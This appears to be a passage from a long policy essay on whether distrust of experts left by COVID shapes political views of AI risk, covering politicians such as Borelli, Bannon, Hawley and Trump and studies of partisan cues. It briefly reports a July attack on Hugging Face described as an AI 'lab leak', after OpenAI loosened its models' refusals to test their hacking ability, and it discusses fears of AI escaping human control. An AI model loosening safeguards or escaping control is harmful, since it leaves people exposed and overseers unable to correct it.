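Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that the danger from AI is unreal. By the sceptics' own account, pandemic restrictions were a bad response to a real disease. Bauer writes that COVID was serious and killed many vulnerable people, and the Great Barrington Declaration proposed shielding the old because the virus was so dangerous to them. If the parallel held, the danger from AI would be real and the dispute would be about how to respond to it.

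In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James Lewis calls the existential threat from AI nonsense and the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong, including fears of famine, overpopulation and the end of oil. His list includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, which he contrasts with 7 million deaths from COVID over three years. That number covers only the deaths that countries reported. The WHO estimated that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. The forecast was not far off about the scale, so it hardly belongs on a list of false alarms. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe, so even he has to judge each danger on its own evidence.

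Even complete distrust of experts does not justify disbelief in AI risk. A woman who has never heard from an expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent. If she thinks experts are four times as likely to warn of one when the danger is real as when it isn't, their warning raises her odds from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17 per cent. Suppose COVID then convinces her that experts would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no longer evidence either way, so she returns to 5 per cent. To go lower, she would need evidence about AI itself, or some reason to think that experts give more warnings when there is no danger.

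People who believe the warnings also rely too heavily on track records. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Bregman (2026) would listen to experts who sound insane but have been right about AI over those who sound reasonable but have been wrong for a decade. The first group's record is more relevant than Fauci's because it concerns AI. But they have mostly predicted how capable AI would become, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, since none has happened.

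The pandemic comparison gives stronger grounds for resisting AI regulation than for discounting warnings about AI. In 2020, frightened governments neglected the harm their measures would do, and the British governments had no plan for ending them. In June 2026, American officials kept an AI model from the public without publishing their reasons. Given those examples, a person can sensibly refuse to give any government open-ended power over AI, however real the danger is. The same person could still accept a law that names the models it covers, makes its tests public, allows appeals and expires unless legislators renew it.

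Delaying such a law is also risky. The UK inquiry thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have prevented a lockdown. In late September 2026, Parekh found governments mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" over AI. If a serious AI accident happened before they finished, officials would probably improvise with existing powers, as the White House did in June.

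## Pandemic sceptics who want AI restrained

Some pandemic sceptics want AI developers restrained because they see them as similar to the health officials of 2020. They think unaccountable experts took risks with other people's lives, and that the people building frontier AI are now doing the same. People who oppose AI regulation because of COVID usually compare the regulators with those officials instead.

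Pandemic sceptics who want AI restrained and those who don't may agree about everything that happened in 2020. Someone who believes that Fauci deceived the country still has to decide whether Fauci's counterpart in 2026 is the official who would license an AI model or the executive who would release it.

The second answer comes easily to supporters of right-wing populism, which sets ordinary people against an elite of officials, experts and large companies. They can distrust both Amodei and a federal agency. But many of them distrusted technology companies before 2020, so their support for restraining AI does not show that distrust carried over from the pandemic. Their records on COVID and the reasons they give for wanting AI restrained are better evidence.

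### Virus laboratories and AI laboratories

Joe Borelli is the clearest case. In November 2020, as a Republican on New York's city council, he announced on Twitter that he would have more than ten people at his house for Thanksgiving, over the state's limit. On 30 August 2026, he compared AI developers with virologists in a Washington Examiner column, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*.

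Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study them. Borelli blames Fauci and other experts for pursuing it without adequate safeguards, and he writes as if it caused the pandemic. The origin of COVID remains unsettled, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that such research could cause a pandemic. That worry predates COVID and is not particular to Republicans. Barack Obama's administration paused federal funding for some of these experiments in 2014.

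He calls the July attack on Hugging Face one of AI's own "lab leaks". The comparison is better than he makes it sound, because in both virology and AI an experiment meant to measure a danger can release it. Virologists make a virus more dangerous to find out how dangerous it could become, and OpenAI had loosened its models' refusals to find out how well they could hack.

The comparison is weaker on funding. Governments pay for much virus research, so Trump could act against gain-of-function work by banning federal funding for it, as he did in a July 2026 executive order. AI companies raise their money privately, so Washington can't stop them by withholding grants and would have to give them orders.

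Borelli accepts this, although he admits that no Republican likes to take the lead on regulation. He wants the government to make companies report AI incidents, and to extend Trump's executive order on cyber threats to models that companies use only internally. He also wants "speed limits" and brakes on development, which he says need not mean slowing down. He supports an agreement with China so that its developers face limits too, and rejects any attempt to stop American companies from building AI responsibly.

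Borelli distrusts experts selectively. His column supports its warning about AI with a statement by 1,370 employees of leading AI companies, who feared that the technology could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. He believes them because they stand to gain most from an unregulated boom. He is willing to trust experts who warn about their own work, but he complains that the virologists played down the risks of theirs.

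Less than three weeks later, a pseudonymous blogger made almost the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. In *A Tale of Two Viruses*, sundance (2026) writes that Wuhan produced one virus and the AI laboratories are producing a "Digital Covid", with regulation in place of vaccination and digital identity cards in place of vaccine passports. Borelli thinks something dangerous has already escaped from a laboratory, whereas sundance expects somebody to stage an AI disaster to frighten voters, but concedes that this is speculation.

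### DeSantis, Bannon and Hawley

Ron DeSantis issued a stay-at-home order for Florida in April 2020, but lifted the state's remaining limits on businesses that September. In 2021 he banned vaccine passports, stopped schools from requiring masks and signed a law restricting vaccine mandates by private employers. He later asked for a grand jury to investigate the vaccine makers, and the jury reported no crimes.

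In December 2025 he proposed state AI rules that would give parents control over children's use of chatbots, forbid chatbots to pose as licensed therapists, limit insurers' use of AI to deny claims, and let local governments turn away data centres. He had already objected to federal proposals to override state AI laws, saying an override would subsidise large technology companies and stop states from protecting children and fighting online censorship.

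Censorship is the most likely link between DeSantis's views on COVID and AI, since YouTube had removed his discussion with the signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration. But Republicans had other grievances about online speech, especially several platforms' suspension of Trump in January 2021. The rest of DeSantis's proposal deals with problems that have little to do with the pandemic.

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, took the virus seriously before most politicians. He renamed his broadcast *War Room: Pandemic* in January 2020 and blamed the Chinese Communist Party. Later that year he promoted a claim that Chinese scientists had made the virus deliberately, and Twitter banned his show's account after he talked of putting Fauci's head on a pike. He later opposed vaccine mandates.

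Since 2021, Steve Bannon's show War Room has had a correspondent, Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Allen has interviewed Nate Soares, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development. In 2025 Bannon fought a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and in October he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. His interest in the subject grew during the fight over vaccines, so his distrust may have carried over from the pandemic to AI. His opposition could also come from an older hostility to Silicon Valley, since he was a populist long before COVID.

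Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is a poor example of pandemic distrust carrying over to AI, because he already distrusted technology companies before COVID. He opened an investigation into Google in 2017, when he was Missouri's attorney general. In December 2021 he voted to overturn Biden's vaccine rule for large employers, and he wrote the 2023 law that ordered the release of intelligence on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the virus. The pandemic may have added to his distrust of technology companies.

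Hawley has also gone further on AI than most of his party. In 2023 he and Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most powerful models. In 2025 they proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced models, partly because people might lose control of them. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026, Hawley called for companies to be liable for harm their models cause, and Democrats praised him, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). His support for testing by federal scientists shows that he does not reject all government experts.

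### Miller and Lowe

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, asked attendees at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington to help shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere. He put the chance that it would lead to human extinction at well over 50 per cent.

Miller did not mention COVID in his talk, though people might take him for a pandemic sceptic because of the other speakers. Bhattacharya spoke at the same conference, and Jeffrey Tucker, who founded the Brownstone Institute, was on the same panel on AI. Miller said he had followed AI for 35 years and had often spoken about its dangers during the previous ten, so his concern is older than the pandemic. His talk is better evidence of how to present the danger to conservatives than of how COVID changed anyone's mind.

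Much of his speech was about the developers' character. He described them as mostly liberal atheists from the San Francisco area who would use AI tutors to teach their own values to other people's children. He compared AI systems with immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate, and asked an audience that wanted strong borders why it was leaving the digital border open. The audience could find these arguments persuasive without trusting computer scientists, but they have very little bearing on whether superintelligence would escape human control.

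The British populist Rupert Lowe called for an international pause on AI in November 2026. He leads Restore Britain, a far-right party he founded after leaving Reform UK, and is its only MP. He left the European Parliament in January 2020 and entered the House of Commons in 2024, so he has no voting record on lockdowns or vaccine mandates to compare with his position on AI.

Others in Parliament besides Lowe wanted AI restrained. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a superintelligence ban proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. By December, Burnham himself was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing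 Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

### Shurk's "AI Is COVID 2.0"

J.B. Shurk's essay for American Thinker, a conservative online magazine, is harder to classify. Its title could mean that AI is a new tool of control, or that the alarm about AI is a new excuse for control. The first reading would suggest that Shurk wants AI restrained.

In *AI Is COVID 2.0*, Shurk (2026) recounts that he spent the spring and summer of 2020 urging people not to throw away the Bill of Rights over what he calls a harsh flu. He thinks the pandemic became a "globalist operation" for surveillance and censorship, and that constitutional rights matter most in emergencies. His subtitle asks readers to keep the Bill of Rights "this time around". Since the Bill of Rights restricts governments but not private companies, his demand is aimed at officials who might use AI to justify taking emergency powers.

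The essay is mainly a warning about how governments would respond to AI. A person could agree with it and still strongly dislike AI. Shurk's description of COVID is wrong, since more than a million Americans died of it, but someone who thought the disease was terrible could still share his view of emergency powers.

Bernie Sanders gave him an example ten days after the essay appeared, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and demanded a pause on advanced systems, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026). Sanders, a Vermont senator who sits with the Democrats, cannot trigger emergency powers with a speech. A president can declare a legal emergency alone, but Sanders would need Congress to pass a law.

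Writing for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) makes a more careful version of the objection in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*. He fears that concern about AI catastrophe will lead state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency. People who want AI restrained could accept this objection if legislators act early enough to make emergency powers unnecessary.

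Some pandemic sceptics oppose both AI and its regulation. A libertarian blog reposted Bate's essay in January 2026 with a preface that described AI as ideal for governments because it collects and sorts so much data, and mocked the idea that the same governments should regulate it. These positions are consistent if the danger comes from the state, because the remedy would then be to stop officials from using AI rather than to have them supervise the companies.

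### Surveillance, jobs, children and loss of control

People who fear surveillance assume that AI will do what its owners tell it, while people who fear losing control of AI assume that it won't. Someone can have both fears about different systems, but the two fears call for different remedies. A person who fears only surveillance may find talk of an AI takeover absurd.

One reader who commented on Bate's essay argued that language models would never reach general intelligence, so nobody needed to work on keeping them under human control. The same reader predicted that the authorities would use AI to run a digital currency and cut off anyone who disobeyed. The comment shows how a person can be terrified of AI and still reject AI safety warnings, though a single comment isn't evidence of how common that combination is.

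Fear of surveillance is most directly connected with COVID, because people recently had to show vaccine passports to enter restaurants. Jim Towey, who ran George W. Bush's office for faith-based charities, sees the same hype and false urgency in AI as in the pandemic. In Aging with Dignity's *The AI Pandemic*, he worries about facial recognition, implanted chips and banks that close the accounts of people they disapprove of. He also expects entry-level jobs to vanish and says neither party sees where AI is heading. He wants a leader to run a "People First" campaign on behalf of workers.

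The fear of job losses has less to do with the pandemic. People worried about machines replacing workers long before 2020, and this worry does not depend on their opinion of Fauci. Miller combined it with a conservative worry about the family, arguing that if AI did all the work, everyone would depend on welfare paid for by AI companies and husbands would no longer be breadwinners.

DeSantis and Hawley's most specific proposals address harm to children. Parents can see what a chatbot has told their child, whereas nobody can show them an AI takeover. The issue is also connected with COVID for parents who think that schools put their children in front of screens for a year. Brad Littlejohn, a conservative Christian writer, links AI with the pandemic in his Substack essay *when the music stops*, and writes that curing a rare childhood cancer would be little consolation if teenage suicides soared.

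Miller told the conference that many people seemed oddly unconcerned when he talked about extinction, because they found it too speculative or too distant. So after a short opening on the subject, he spent most of the talk on education, work, marriage and religion, and on what would happen to them even if humanity survived. This was a sensible way to win allies, but they may be satisfied with less than he wants. A parent who supports him because of chatbots, for example, might stop once companies had installed good parental controls.

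Borelli mainly fears that humans will lose control of AI. Hawley has this fear as well as the others, and so does Bannon, judging by the statement he signed. DeSantis's 2025 proposal dealt mostly with present harms. These distinctions matter because a law that protects children from chatbots would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who would enforce the restraint

Pandemic sceptics who want AI restrained must rely on governments and international institutions, the only bodies powerful enough to restrain it and the ones Bate thinks behaved worst during the pandemic. Bate calls this the "Oversight Paradox". He notes that the people most worried about AI disagree about how dangerous it is. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky expect catastrophe by default, while researchers such as Russell think careful governance could keep AI under control, but both groups want some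 form of restraint.

Bate concludes that calls for broad oversight deserve at least as much scrutiny as claims that AI is inevitable, and he calls institutional failure itself an existential danger. He does not ask for AI to be restrained. His paradox is a serious problem for Borelli or Bannon, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A bad regulator is easier to remove than an AI system that has taken control, and American legislatures took powers back from health officials after 2020. If Soares and Yudkowsky are even partly right, a clumsy regulator might be the smaller risk.

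Pandemic sceptics who want AI restrained face a difficulty, because restraint requires officials to make companies obey and technical experts to recognise a dangerous model. The remedies they prefer depend on officials and experts to different degrees.

| Remedy | Who has supported it | Who would enforce it | What technical experts would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on camera surveillance | Hawley | Legislators and judges | Very little |
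| Rules on chatbots and children | DeSantis, Hawley | Mainly state officials | Check age limits and parental controls |
| Liability for harm | Hawley | Judges and juries | Give evidence for each side |
| Compulsory incident reports | Borelli | A federal agency | Interpret the reports |
| Ban or pause | Bannon, Miller, Lowe | Governments, probably under a treaty | Decide which systems it covers |

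Limits on surveillance avoid the difficulty best. Hawley has fought the traffic-camera network run by Flock, a company that sells to police forces. A law restricting how police may use such cameras takes power away from officials, which is what someone who hated vaccine passports would want, but it would not make frontier AI any safer.

Liability should also appeal to pandemic sceptics. Federal law protected COVID vaccine makers from nearly all lawsuits, and many sceptics resented that protection. If AI companies had to pay for the harm they caused, no new agency would be needed, and each side in a trial could call its own experts and question the other side's. That would answer the complaint that the authorities silenced dissenting scientists in 2020, though jurors would still have to decide which expert to believe.

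Legal liability works badly for the largest dangers. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion. The threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than about that much on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Legislators could make AI companies buy insurance, although no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Insurers would send in their own experts, and some sceptics might trust them more than federal ones, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk.

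State control gives the decisions to officials whom voters know better and can remove more easily. For DeSantis, it also gives them to his own government. During the pandemic he stopped school boards from requiring masks, so he did not treat local control as a general principle. States can enforce rules on chatbots and children without much help from AI researchers, and a county can refuse a data centre by a simple vote. But the company can build the data centre elsewhere, and a dangerous model trained in Texas could attack computers in Florida. A state that wanted to prevent such an attack would have to examine the model beforehand, and would need the same kind of technical staff as a federal agency.

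A ban would not require officials to weigh costs and benefits in each case, but somebody would still have to define what it covered. Governments could base the definition on the computing power used to train a model, which takes much less judgement to measure than the model's abilities. But developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year unless experts revised it.

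The statement that Bannon signed gives scientists an even larger role. It says the ban on superintelligence should stay until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Bannon, who wanted Fauci's head on a pike, therefore agreed that scientists should help decide when the ban ends. He may not mind, because the ban stays in place as long as they disagree. In 2020 governments cited scientific agreement as a reason to impose restrictions, but under this rule scientists would have to agree before a restriction could be lifted. Bate would probably object that such a rule could make emergency controls permanent.

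Miller's other proposal was to make building superintelligence a moral disgrace, which would require no officials. It would work only if developers cared what their critics thought. Coxon said that many of his colleagues sincerely believed their work could kill everyone, and they carried on with it. Disapproval from conservatives they seldom meet seems unlikely to have more effect.

An international pause would be hardest to accept for people who distrust distant authority. Lowe, who had sat in the European Parliament for the Brexit Party, launched his organisation in 2025 with the words "Low tax, small state" (*Press Release from Rupert Lowe MP, 'Restore Britain' Movement*). He could fairly answer that a treaty between independent countries, which any of them may leave, is not the European Union. But foreign inspectors would still need access to British data centres, because countries would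 pause only if they could check that their rivals had paused too.

Borelli cites Ronald Reagan's negotiations with the Soviet Union, which conservatives tend to admire, as a precedent. Reagan's 1987 treaty eliminating medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and the United States created a federal agency to carry out the inspections. Reagan distrusted both the Soviet government and large government at home, but he accepted the inspections and the agency because the inspectors went to missile sites and left ordinary citizens alone. AI would be harder to inspect because models, unlike missiles, can be copied.

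Borelli also relied on the Trump administration to do the restraining. Two weeks after his column appeared, Trump called AI risks a hoax.

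## What party leaders have told their supporters about AI risk

Any gap between the parties over AI could reflect distrust of experts carried over from COVID, but the main alternative explanation is that supporters take cues from their party's leaders. The first weeks of the pandemic show that such cues can work quickly and depend little on what people think of scientists.

### How leaders divided the public over COVID

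Most people follow politics loosely and have no settled opinion about a new, technical problem. They can save effort by adopting the view of politicians they already trust, and some also do it to show which side they are on. Supporters of both parties tend to agree with each other when their leaders say much the same thing, but if the leaders disagree, supporters who hear mainly their own side move apart.

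Jon Green and colleagues (2020) measured how much the leaders disagreed about COVID. They collected 30,887 tweets about the disease by members of Congress from mid-January to the end of March 2020, and trained a model to predict each author's party from the text and date. They used the model's accuracy to measure how much the parties' messages differed. Democrats tweeted more, about 71 times each compared with 45 for Republicans, and focused on public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and business. The difference peaked in mid-February, when hardly any Americans knew someone who had caught the virus.

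The most famous cue from a party leader about COVID was ambiguous. At a rally in South Carolina on 28 February 2020, Trump accused Democrats of politicising the coronavirus, mentioned the Russia investigation and his impeachment, and said "this is their new hoax". His opponents said he had called the virus a hoax. He replied the next day that he had meant the Democrats' attacks on his handling of it, and the transcript supports that reading. But he also compared the virus with seasonal flu in the same speech, so a supporter could easily have concluded that the alarm was exaggerated.

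Three weeks later the public had divided too. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, surveyed 3,000 American adults between 20 and 23 March 2020, when the first states were telling people to stay at home. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who said they had taken each precaution. For comparison, it also shows the gaps between people with family incomes of $150,000 and $50,000, and between college graduates and people who had only finished high school. Each figure adjusts for other differences between the groups.

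| Precaution | Democrats minus Republicans | Higher minus lower income | Graduates minus non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for information on COVID | 19 | 0 | −3 |
| Avoided contact with others | 17 | 8 | −3 |
| Avoided gatherings | 12 | 1 | −4 |
| Quarantined themselves | 12 | 2 | −4 |
| Washed hands more | 9 | 5 | −5 |
| Bought sanitiser | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Changed travel plans | 6 | 15 | −8 |

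Party mattered more than income for everything except travel. Gadarian and colleagues also checked whether Democrats were more careful because they lived nearer to the outbreaks, lived under stricter local rules, or watched less right-wing news. None of these explained the gap. They then used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of each of 38 attitudes and behaviours from a list of 87. It picked being a Democrat 31 times. The next most frequent choice was having only a high-school education, which it picked 17 times.

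A single survey can't prove that leaders caused the division, and Gadarian and colleagues do not claim that it does. In 2014, when Barack Obama was president, Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola. This suggests that Republicans' reaction to an epidemic depends a good deal on who is president, and not just on how much they care about epidemics in general.

At the time of the survey, Republicans were already taking fewer precautions than Democrats, before most of the disputes that later reduced their trust in scientists. The Pew figures show that their confidence in scientists had not yet fallen in April 2020. The parties could come to disagree about AI in the same way, even if distrust from COVID doesn't carry over.

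Canada shows what can happen when leaders agree. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) searched some 33,000 tweets by Canadian members of Parliament and read the 1,260 that were about COVID. In those tweets, no member of the three main parties called the concern overblown. Merkley and colleagues also used a survey of 2,499 Canadians from early April 2020. After they controlled for ideology and background, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought COVID was or how much they kept their distance from others. Ideology did make some difference, with people who held consistently left-wing views scoring 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale of perceived severity and people who held consistently right-wing views scoring 0.71. The comparison with the United States is consistent with the theory that people take cues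 from their party's leaders, but it doesn't prove the theory, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined smartphone location data with 13,334 survey responses and found that the partisan gap in the United States persisted until at least February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying from COVID-19.

Leaders have less influence after people have made up their minds. In August 2021 Trump told a rally in Alabama to get vaccinated, and some of the crowd booed him. Experiments from that year had mixed results. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85 per cent more likely than a control group to say yes rather than no when asked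 if they intended to get it. Another trial, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found only weak evidence that he was especially persuasive with conservatives. It recruited unvaccinated people in April 2021, when half of American adults had already had a dose, so many of its participants had probably decided against the vaccine.

### Sacks, Trump and Vance on AI

The Trump administration had been playing down AI safety for well over a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also advised the audience to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may benefit that company. In an interview that May, he said he had read a well-known scenario of AI escaping human control. He responded to the idea of a pause by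 saying that China might not pause too.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, went further in November 2025, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to manufacture Americans' distrust of AI, Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on work by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors, most of them in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good they can. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

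Open Philanthropy does fund work on AI risk, and told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan efforts to manage that risk. But the poll is poor evidence of a plot, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which the donors don't pay to publicise. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Sacks and the other hosts of his podcast suggested that the new alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election.

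On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote in a series of posts on his Truth Social network that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that it pleased only China. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not be taking over.

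Basu writes that Trump put the AI warnings in the same class as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. ABC News reported that he also suggested the people asking for AI guardrails had warned about climate change before. This resembles the argument from pandemic overreach, because in both, experts' past false alarms are the reason to ignore a new warning. But climate change is real, so it is a bad example of a false alarm, and Trump was calling it a hoax years before COVID.

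Neither Basu nor ABC News reports that Trump mentioned COVID, and there is no good evidence that he has used the pandemic to argue against AI warnings. He has reasons to avoid the subject, since he was president when the lockdowns began and has often claimed credit for the vaccines that many of his supporters dislike. Some listeners may still have remembered the "new hoax" of 2020. Basu thinks part of the appeal for Trump was an elite class of experts telling him no. That would fit the pandemic, but it fits the older dispute over climate science just as well.

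His message was more complicated than the word "hoax" suggests. In the same posts he said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that the government had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies. On 19 September he wrote that the existing justice system could deal with bad uses of AI, and Michael Lind used that post in his case against new rules. A Republican could conclude either that there is nothing to fear or that AI is dangerous but Trump has it under control. Someone who drew the second conclusion could believe much of an AI safety warning and stay loyal to the president.

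TechRadar quoted Vance that week as saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (*AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, 2026). The remark, like his speech in Paris, is about what the companies want, and in making it he did not tell Republicans that the danger is imaginary.

### Republicans who disagreed

Republicans in Congress had already rejected Trump's position on AI once. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill containing a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was surprised to learn of the clause afterwards and said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. Greene had been one of the loudest opponents of COVID mandates in Congress. South Carolina's Republican attorney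 general, Alan Wilson, called this attempt to limit AI regulation "federal overreach", Fortune (2025) reported.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, which would have limited state AI laws. Senators agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz had championed the clause, but he voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed and he was clearly going to lose. Blackburn was worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. The vote shows that Republican senators would not shield AI companies from every state law, but it is little evidence of whether they thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

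Trump tried again that November. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) describes much the same resistance, including from DeSantis. Trump then signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (Axios, 2026) reports that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to him in March 2026 that they were "deeply concerned" about federal officials pressing Utah and other states to drop their bills. This letter is better evidence than the Senate vote because its signers defended laws aimed at risks from the leading AI laboratories as well as laws to protect children.

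The "hoax" posts led to more direct disagreement. The same day, John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that AI carried "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. He also wanted a "light touch" and complained that some people always talk about the worst case. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) report in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Cruz was helping, although he thought the companies were seeking favours.

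Later that week the cable channel MS NOW reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took the risks seriously, and called this an unusually broad break with Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises the lawmakers' comments. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast the only vote to keep the ban on state laws, said of AI risk, "It's not a hoax." Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who usually sides with Trump, agreed. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana talked about a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

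The dozen or so Republicans who disagreed with Trump were around one in twenty of the party's roughly 270 members of Congress. Reporters had gone looking for disagreement, but Republicans seldom contradict Trump by name, and some who agreed with their dissenting colleagues probably kept quiet. Tillis was retiring and had little to lose, but Norman's and Kennedy's disagreement is harder to discount.

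Cramer's remark also suggests that voters may have been leading the politicians. If Republican lawmakers spoke up because their constituents were already worried, their statements are a result of public opinion as well as an influence on it. Trump's posts may also have been a response to voters, but if so, he had misjudged them badly by Cramer's account.

House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president, saying Trump had meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years. He added, "We've all seen this movie before," and said that an election was 49 days away, a catastrophe had been created and the media had been spun up. He did not name COVID, though he may have been thinking of 2020, as Gary Bauer was in an article published the same day. According to Kight and colleagues, Johnson also said that Congress might need to act, though he mostly wanted the companies to police themselves.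 In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he rejects a moratorium because, he says, America would lose its lead over China.

Republican voters would have heard more or less of this disagreement depending on where they got their news. In *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, Lower (2026) told readers of the conservative site RedState that opponents had blocked Kennedy's bill to require an AI kill switch, and that there was a "happy consensus" among Republicans. She reported that party leaders called the fear-mongering a political hoax. MS NOW, which has a mostly liberal audience, published its story about a Republican revolt the same week.

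### The Democrats' position

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called in September 2026 for companies to slow AI development to avoid a possible catastrophe. Kight and colleagues found that the panic in Congress was mostly among Democrats, and Trump accused Democrats of stoking it. By mid-September, a voter who knew nothing else about AI could therefore have told which party was more worried.

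Democrats agreed much less about what to do. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and the Republican Jay Obernolte had proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which some Democrats and AI safety campaigners disliked. Roll Call reported that Jeffries nevertheless cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. Trahan said the bill should be only a start.

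Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards with independent testing rather than light regulation. She was not part of the talks between Thune and Klobuchar. Representative Ted Lieu of California and a Texas Republican had a bill that would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause, and spoke at the same Washington event as Trahan and Steve Bannon on 15 September.

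Other Democrats were more concerned about AI's economic effects. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed taxing AI companies' profits to retrain people who lose their jobs, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders warned that AI would worsen inequality. The Daily Herald quotes Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as saying that neither party's coalition was uniform on technology and that the political spectrum was "sometimes a circle".

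The leaders' positions in September 2026 can be compared first on what they said about the danger of AI, and then on what they wanted to do about it.

| Leader | Catastrophic danger from AI | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Trump (R) | A hoax | Existing law and a strong president |
| Johnson (R) | Overstated | Companies police themselves, perhaps some legislation |
| Thune (R) | Potentially consequential | Light federal guardrails for frontier models |
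| Tillis (R) | Real | Industry writes rules, Congress makes some of them law |
| Jeffries (D) | Possibly catastrophic | Slow the pace of development |
| Cantwell (D) | Serious enough to need real safeguards | Strong federal standards and independent testing |
| Sanders (sits with D) | A national emergency | Pause advanced systems |

The Democrats in the table disagree about how to respond to AI, but they fairly consistently told their voters that it is dangerous. The Republicans also disagree about whether it is dangerous, so their voters could find a prominent Republican to support almost any view.

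### Why early AI laws were bipartisan

State lawmakers of both parties passed AI laws together a few years earlier. To find out why, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied how three states passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022 (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026).

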